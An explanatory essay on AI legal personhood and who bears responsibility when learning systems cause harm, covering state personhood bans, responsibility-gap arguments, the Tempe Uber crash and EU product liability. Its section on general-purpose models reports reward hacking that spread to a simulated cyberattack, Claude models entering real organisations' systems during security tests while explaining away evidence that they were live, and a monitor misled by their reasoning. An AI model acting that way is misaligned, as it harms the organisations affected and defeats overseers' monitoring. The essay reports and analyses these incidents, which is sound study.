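Gervais and Nay take a middle position, separating an AI's legal status from whether the law may treat its behaviour as intentional. Courts can find intent without knowing what a person was actually thinking. In a 1954 American case, a man who had agreed in writing to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had seemed serious. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and attribute that conduct to the people or companies behind it.

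To show that AI behaviour can look purposeful, Gervais and Nay told an AI agent to set up a web server with a login system and then sabotaged its work with missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted settings. In fifty trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal, and it almost never just repeated a command that had failed. Courts often infer purpose when people persist in this way. Fifty attempts at one programming task are weak evidence about AI in general, but Gervais and Nay need only show that the behaviour occurs.

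Gervais and Nay propose that courts consider five factors: how independently the system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where it is deployed. If an AI sales agent offers a customer a discount that no employee approved, a court could hold the company to the offer without deciding whether the AI meant it. Gervais and Nay argue that this isn't personhood under another name, because the AI gains no rights and a human or company always remains responsible.

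In practice this is close to what Bryson wants, and Gervais and Nay also warn that personhood could shift blame away from people who still have control. They add a way to handle conduct that no individual intended. Bryson emphasizes design decisions, so it is less clear how she would handle such conduct.

### Laws on AI personhood

The European Parliament's proposal came to nothing. In the United States, several states have legislated against AI personhood:

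| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bars personhood for AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" for the state's legal code | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood for AI and many other things | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person" | Passed in April 2026 and reportedly signed |
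| Oklahoma | Would deny AI personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio | Would deny AI personhood, property and liability | Pending in June 2026 |
| Missouri | Would declare AI nonsentient and deny it personhood | Pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Would deny AI personhood and stop people using AI as a shield from criminal liability | Proposed in September 2026 |

South Carolina and Washington also had bills pending in June. The Regulatory Review counts North Dakota's law as a ban, but Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, explains that legislators removed the prohibition before passing the law. Sources disagree on whether Tennessee's bill became law. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) records large majorities in both chambers, and its *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed the bill,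 but The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June. James (2026) reports the Kentucky proposal in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

Some sponsors of bills against AI personhood make arguments much like Bryson's. The Ohio bill's sponsor wants courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). Other motives have little to do with liability. Liebman says Idaho's sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves.

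Under a ban on AI personhood, companies are still legal persons, even if an AI runs them. Ohio's bill deals with this by barring AI from leadership positions in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*).

Rost objects that none of the bans expires or requires legislators to revisit the science, and suggests that Oklahoma could have made its bill lapse after ten years unless renewed. Bryson's argument is compatible with that. She thinks society can refuse AI legal personhood without deciding whether a machine has experiences, so a legislature that follows her need not declare AI nonsentient, as Missouri's bill would.

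## Whether responsibility can be traced when systems learn and act on their own

If the law and society refuse to treat a machine as a person, then either a human or a company is responsible for the harm it does, or nobody is. Bryson and Theodorou think a human or a company always is. Philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps disagree, and point to machines that learn.

### The responsibility gap

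Andreas Matthias named the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from a principle that most people already apply to each other, that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions determine who had control. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode.

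Bryson applies much the same rule to robots. Matthias argues that it fails for a machine that keeps learning in use, such as a group of lifts in an office tower that adapts to the flow of people by trial and error. In his example, the lifts one day leave an executive waiting for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer may have proved that the average waiting time would eventually approach the minimum, but it could not have known what the lifts would do that day, because by then their behaviour depended on the traffic in the building. It is also hard to call the delay a defect, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

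Human supervision does not solve the problem, because many of these machines work too fast for a supervisor or have information that the supervisor lacks. Matthias also thinks that society will not give up these machines, since simpler ones cannot do the same work. That leaves a choice between blaming people for things they could not control and accepting that nobody is responsible.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. An agent built on a language model responds to its developer's standing instructions, the user's request, text it has generated, and output from its tools or other agents. No single person controls this combination of inputs, so an agent might commit a crime for which nobody is responsible.

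*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a different difficulty. An agent's owner may die while the agent keeps running, or may hide behind anonymous shell companies. Better records would help here, and the Principles of Robotics already include a requirement that anyone be able to find out who is responsible for a robot. Records do not help with Matthias's lifts, because everybody already knows who built and runs them.

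### The decision to release an unpredictable system

Bryson and Theodorou can reply that releasing a system you cannot predict is a decision the maker fully controls. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it did not properly advertise the dangers. He treats this as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell.

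A zoo that leaves a tiger's gate open is not excused because it could not predict whom the tiger would bite. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes a similar argument about a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that then kills the wrong person. It argues that the commander had control because the commander could have left the weapon switched off. But having that choice is not enough to make someone responsible. A driver also chooses to start a car, and nobody blames the driver when a hidden brake fault causes a crash. Responsibility depends on what the person knew, or should have known, when making the choice.

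Makers usually know a good deal about the kinds of harm their systems can cause. The Blog of the APA's *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025) lists several familiar weaknesses: AI systems struggle when the world differs from their training data, chatbots confidently make things up, and automation changes how people behave. A company that knows this has a duty to watch for such failures, even if it cannot predict the next one. Matthias sets too strict a standard when he dismisses statistical knowledge on the grounds that knowing 97 per cent of lifts perform well is no guarantee against error. No brake manufacturer can offer a guarantee either, and people still expect it to answer for the risks it knowingly takes.

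Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, considers a harder case, in which a care home uses a robot that helps residents stand up and adapts to each person's preferences. Its developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists to make it safe. When a resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, the robot pulls too hard and injures his shoulders and wrists.

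Porter traces responsibility to the people who chose to delegate the lifting to a machine, including the manager who used the robot and the people who designed and approved it. They are responsible in that others may fairly judge them for the injury. Their blame depends on whether they avoided negligence, whether they considered moral values when assessing the risk, and whether the robot's purpose justified that risk. If all three conditions were met, they could be responsible for Tom's injury without being blameworthy.

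In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener also separates responsibility from blame, using Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck. He owes the parents an account of what he did and an assurance that he took care. Kiener thinks the same applies to everyone who contributes to an accident with a driverless car, including engineers, testers and users, so the difficulty is that too many people are responsible rather than too few.

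These replies shrink the gap but do not close it. A carefully tested system with a worthwhile purpose may still do a kind of harm that nobody could have foreseen, and then perhaps nobody deserves blame. Such gaps may be tolerable. Champagne (2025) reports that the philosopher Peter Königs accepts that they exist but denies that they are a problem.

### Blame and legal liability

Matthias mostly discusses moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes the problem as a mismatch between how much responsibility people feel somebody should bear and how much the leading theories allow them to assign. The gap is in moral responsibility. Under strict liability, a court can order a company to pay without finding that it deserves blame.

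Bryson and Theodorou want liability to change how companies behave, so they do not need to show that anyone is blameworthy. But their own test, due diligence, creates a different gap. The makers of the lifting robot might well pass that test, and Tom would then bear the cost of his injuries. Under strict liability the makers would pay anyway, so they would have a reason to look for dangers that accepted industry standards do not yet cover. However, some companies might respond by keeping useful products off the market.

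Transparency does not close every responsibility gap either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish a gap in culpability from gaps in people's ability to explain and account for what a system did. Da Silva points out that making AI easier to explain could improve public accountability and still leave nobody culpable.

### Whether design excuses the machine

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, asks whether the machine itself could be morally responsible. For Courtenage, a morally responsible agent must control its actions, intend them, and know what harm they will do. Companies seem to meet these conditions through their policies and voting procedures, although they are not conscious. An intelligent machine seems to meet them too, since it can rank its options, represent a goal and store a concept of harm.

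Courtenage nevertheless argues that the machine is not responsible, because its designers determined its goals. If one person secretly manipulates another's beliefs and desires so that the victim can only choose to harm a third person, the victim acts on those desires but is not responsible, because they came from someone else. A machine is always in the victim's position. Adding randomness does not change this, because the designers decided to add it and programmed the machine to follow the result. Letting the machine rewrite its own code does not help either, because it would evaluate each change by standards that came from the original design. The excuse does not apply to companies, because their human members can bring in values of their own.

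This supports Bryson and Theodorou's refusal to blame machines, but it does not show that the designers are to blame. Manipulators are normally guilty because they wanted the harm, whereas the designers of Matthias's lifts did not want anyone to miss a meeting.

Courtenage also admits that a loose enough design might weaken a machine's excuse for what it does. For example, designers might tell a robot only to make humans happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how. Teachers and parents influence people without removing their responsibility, so a designer's influence may also stop excusing a machine below some threshold, which Courtenage does not specify. Even below that threshold, the makers would still have chosen to release a machine with so few limits.

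### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety operator, was behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's records to reconstruct what happened. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her previous movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software recognised the emergency, with 1.2 seconds left, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber had programmed it to do so to prevent needless hard braking. Uber had also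 disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two operators to one, Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone.

Bryson and Theodorou wrote in 2019 that after every death involving a driverless car, newspapers had shown within a week what the car perceived and why it acted as it did. That is too optimistic about the Tempe crash, where the Board took about two months to publish a preliminary report and twenty to publish its full findings. But they were right that investigators could use records to trace the failure to particular human decisions.

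The courts divided the blame quite differently from what one might expect after reading those records. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors charged no Uber engineer or manager. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

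The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human absorbs the blame, despite having had little control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. Vasquez only partly fits this description, because watching the road was the job and an attentive operator could probably have braked. The Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's safety procedures and the company's failure to deal with people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Vasquez may have deserved some blame but received more than a fair share.

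*Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) gives the clearer example of a passenger blamed for a self-driving car's crash despite having no control over its driving. People do not always judge this way, however. In experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held developers causally responsible even when they gave an AI a leading role in causing harm. Adding a developer to the story lowered the causal responsibility they assigned to the human user but barely changed what they assigned to the AI. This suggests that the nearest human is most at risk of blame when nobody mentions the developer.

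### General-purpose models

Uber's engineers could point to the rule that delayed the brakes. It is harder to find a comparable rule in a general-purpose language model. Bryson and Theodorou claimed in 2019 that it is "not hard to ring fence" what a system can change by learning, even in deep neural networks. This is still true in one respect, because developers can stop training a model before they release it, so that its parameters stay fixed in use, unlike those of Matthias's lifts.

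Confining what the model learns during training is much harder, because the same parameters serve many tasks. In a driverless car, by contrast, the module that learns about traffic cannot alter the one that holds the map. The AI company Anthropic deliberately trained a version of its model Claude to exploit flaws in its training tasks, earning rewards without doing the tasks as intended. The habit spread to other tasks. In a simplified simulation of a cyberattack, the version trained this way carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while eight other Claude models never did.

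Real incidents in 2026 tested the claim further. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests, and the company later found a fourth incident. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left them connected. The instructions also did not say which systems were part of the exercise.

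Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it assessed the models more critically, finding that they had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Nobody had specified this conduct. In the most serious case, researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

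The investigation did find a relevant human decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model involved. One was trained with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible instead of getting round a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found much more usable. At the time, the company had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy and little evidence that they would help. It now considers leaving them out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, although it found no single root cause. Its tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe.

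Bryson and Theodorou could reasonably say that people made the decisions that mattered. People connected the models to the internet, wrote incomplete instructions and chose which version to release. Anthropic itself believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But the choice between versions looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. A company can be responsible for such a choice without having been careless, and might be excused under a due diligence test.

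The incidents also complicate the use of logs, because a model's explanation of its actions is less reliable than a record of what it did. Anthropic could search roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases, but it had initially relied too much on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. One of its automated monitors made the same mistake, flagging about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50 per cent when it could not.

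### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were at fault. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, so the 1985 directive still governs products already on sale in early December 2026.

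Under the new directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Bryson and Theodorou could give Matthias almost exactly this reply. The manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale if they come from updates under its control or from its failure to supply necessary security updates.

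Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and must presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. They must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This is close to Bryson's suggestion that missing records should count against the company.

Part of the gap remains. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Member states may restrict this defence, and courts will have to decide how it fits with the preamble's statement about unexpected behaviour.

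The directive also covers only death, injury, property damage and data loss suffered by human beings, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. Tom could claim for his injuries if the robot was defective. Matthias's executive could not claim for a missed meeting, and the organisations whose systems Claude entered could not claim at all. They would have to rely on contracts or other national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

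American law varies by state. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design.

### Developers, deployers and users

Several companies may contribute to one AI product. Suppose a developer licenses a language model to a firm that turns it into an app for managing medication. A hospital gives the app to a patient, who follows its advice, takes the wrong dose and falls ill. The developer may say that its terms forbade medical use, the firm may say that it could not inspect the model, and the hospital may say that it relied on the firm.

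Under the new directive, the patient could claim against the firm as the manufacturer of the app. The developer could also be liable if the model was a defective component. If both are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either, and the two then divide the cost between them. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer, but it is unclear how much retraining would count as substantial modification. The hospital did not make the app, so a claim against it would normally depend on national law and on whether it was careless. The patient's own carelessness could reduce the compensation.

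It may be especially hard to show that the model was defective. A general-purpose model that occasionally gives a wrong dose may be acceptable for drafting letters but unsafe for medicine, so the defect may lie in how the firm used it. The developer knows most about the model's weaknesses, while the firm knows most about the patients. A rule that made only one of them liable would give the other less reason to share what it knows.

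Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap in AI comes down to the older problems of many hands and collective agency, where many people contribute to an outcome and it is hard to say who is responsible. This argument fits the medication app better than Matthias's lifts. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, warn that no single party controls every step leading to such an outcome, and that talk of a system's "autonomy" can draw attention away from the human decisions behind it.

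Sometimes the parties disagree about what the AI did. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe a lawsuit that families of deceased patients brought against the American insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. The families allege that an algorithm denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company kept using it despite knowing its error rate was 90 per cent. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the algorithm never made decisions about coverage. A court has to establish whether the software or the people who used it made the decision before it can divide responsibility between them.
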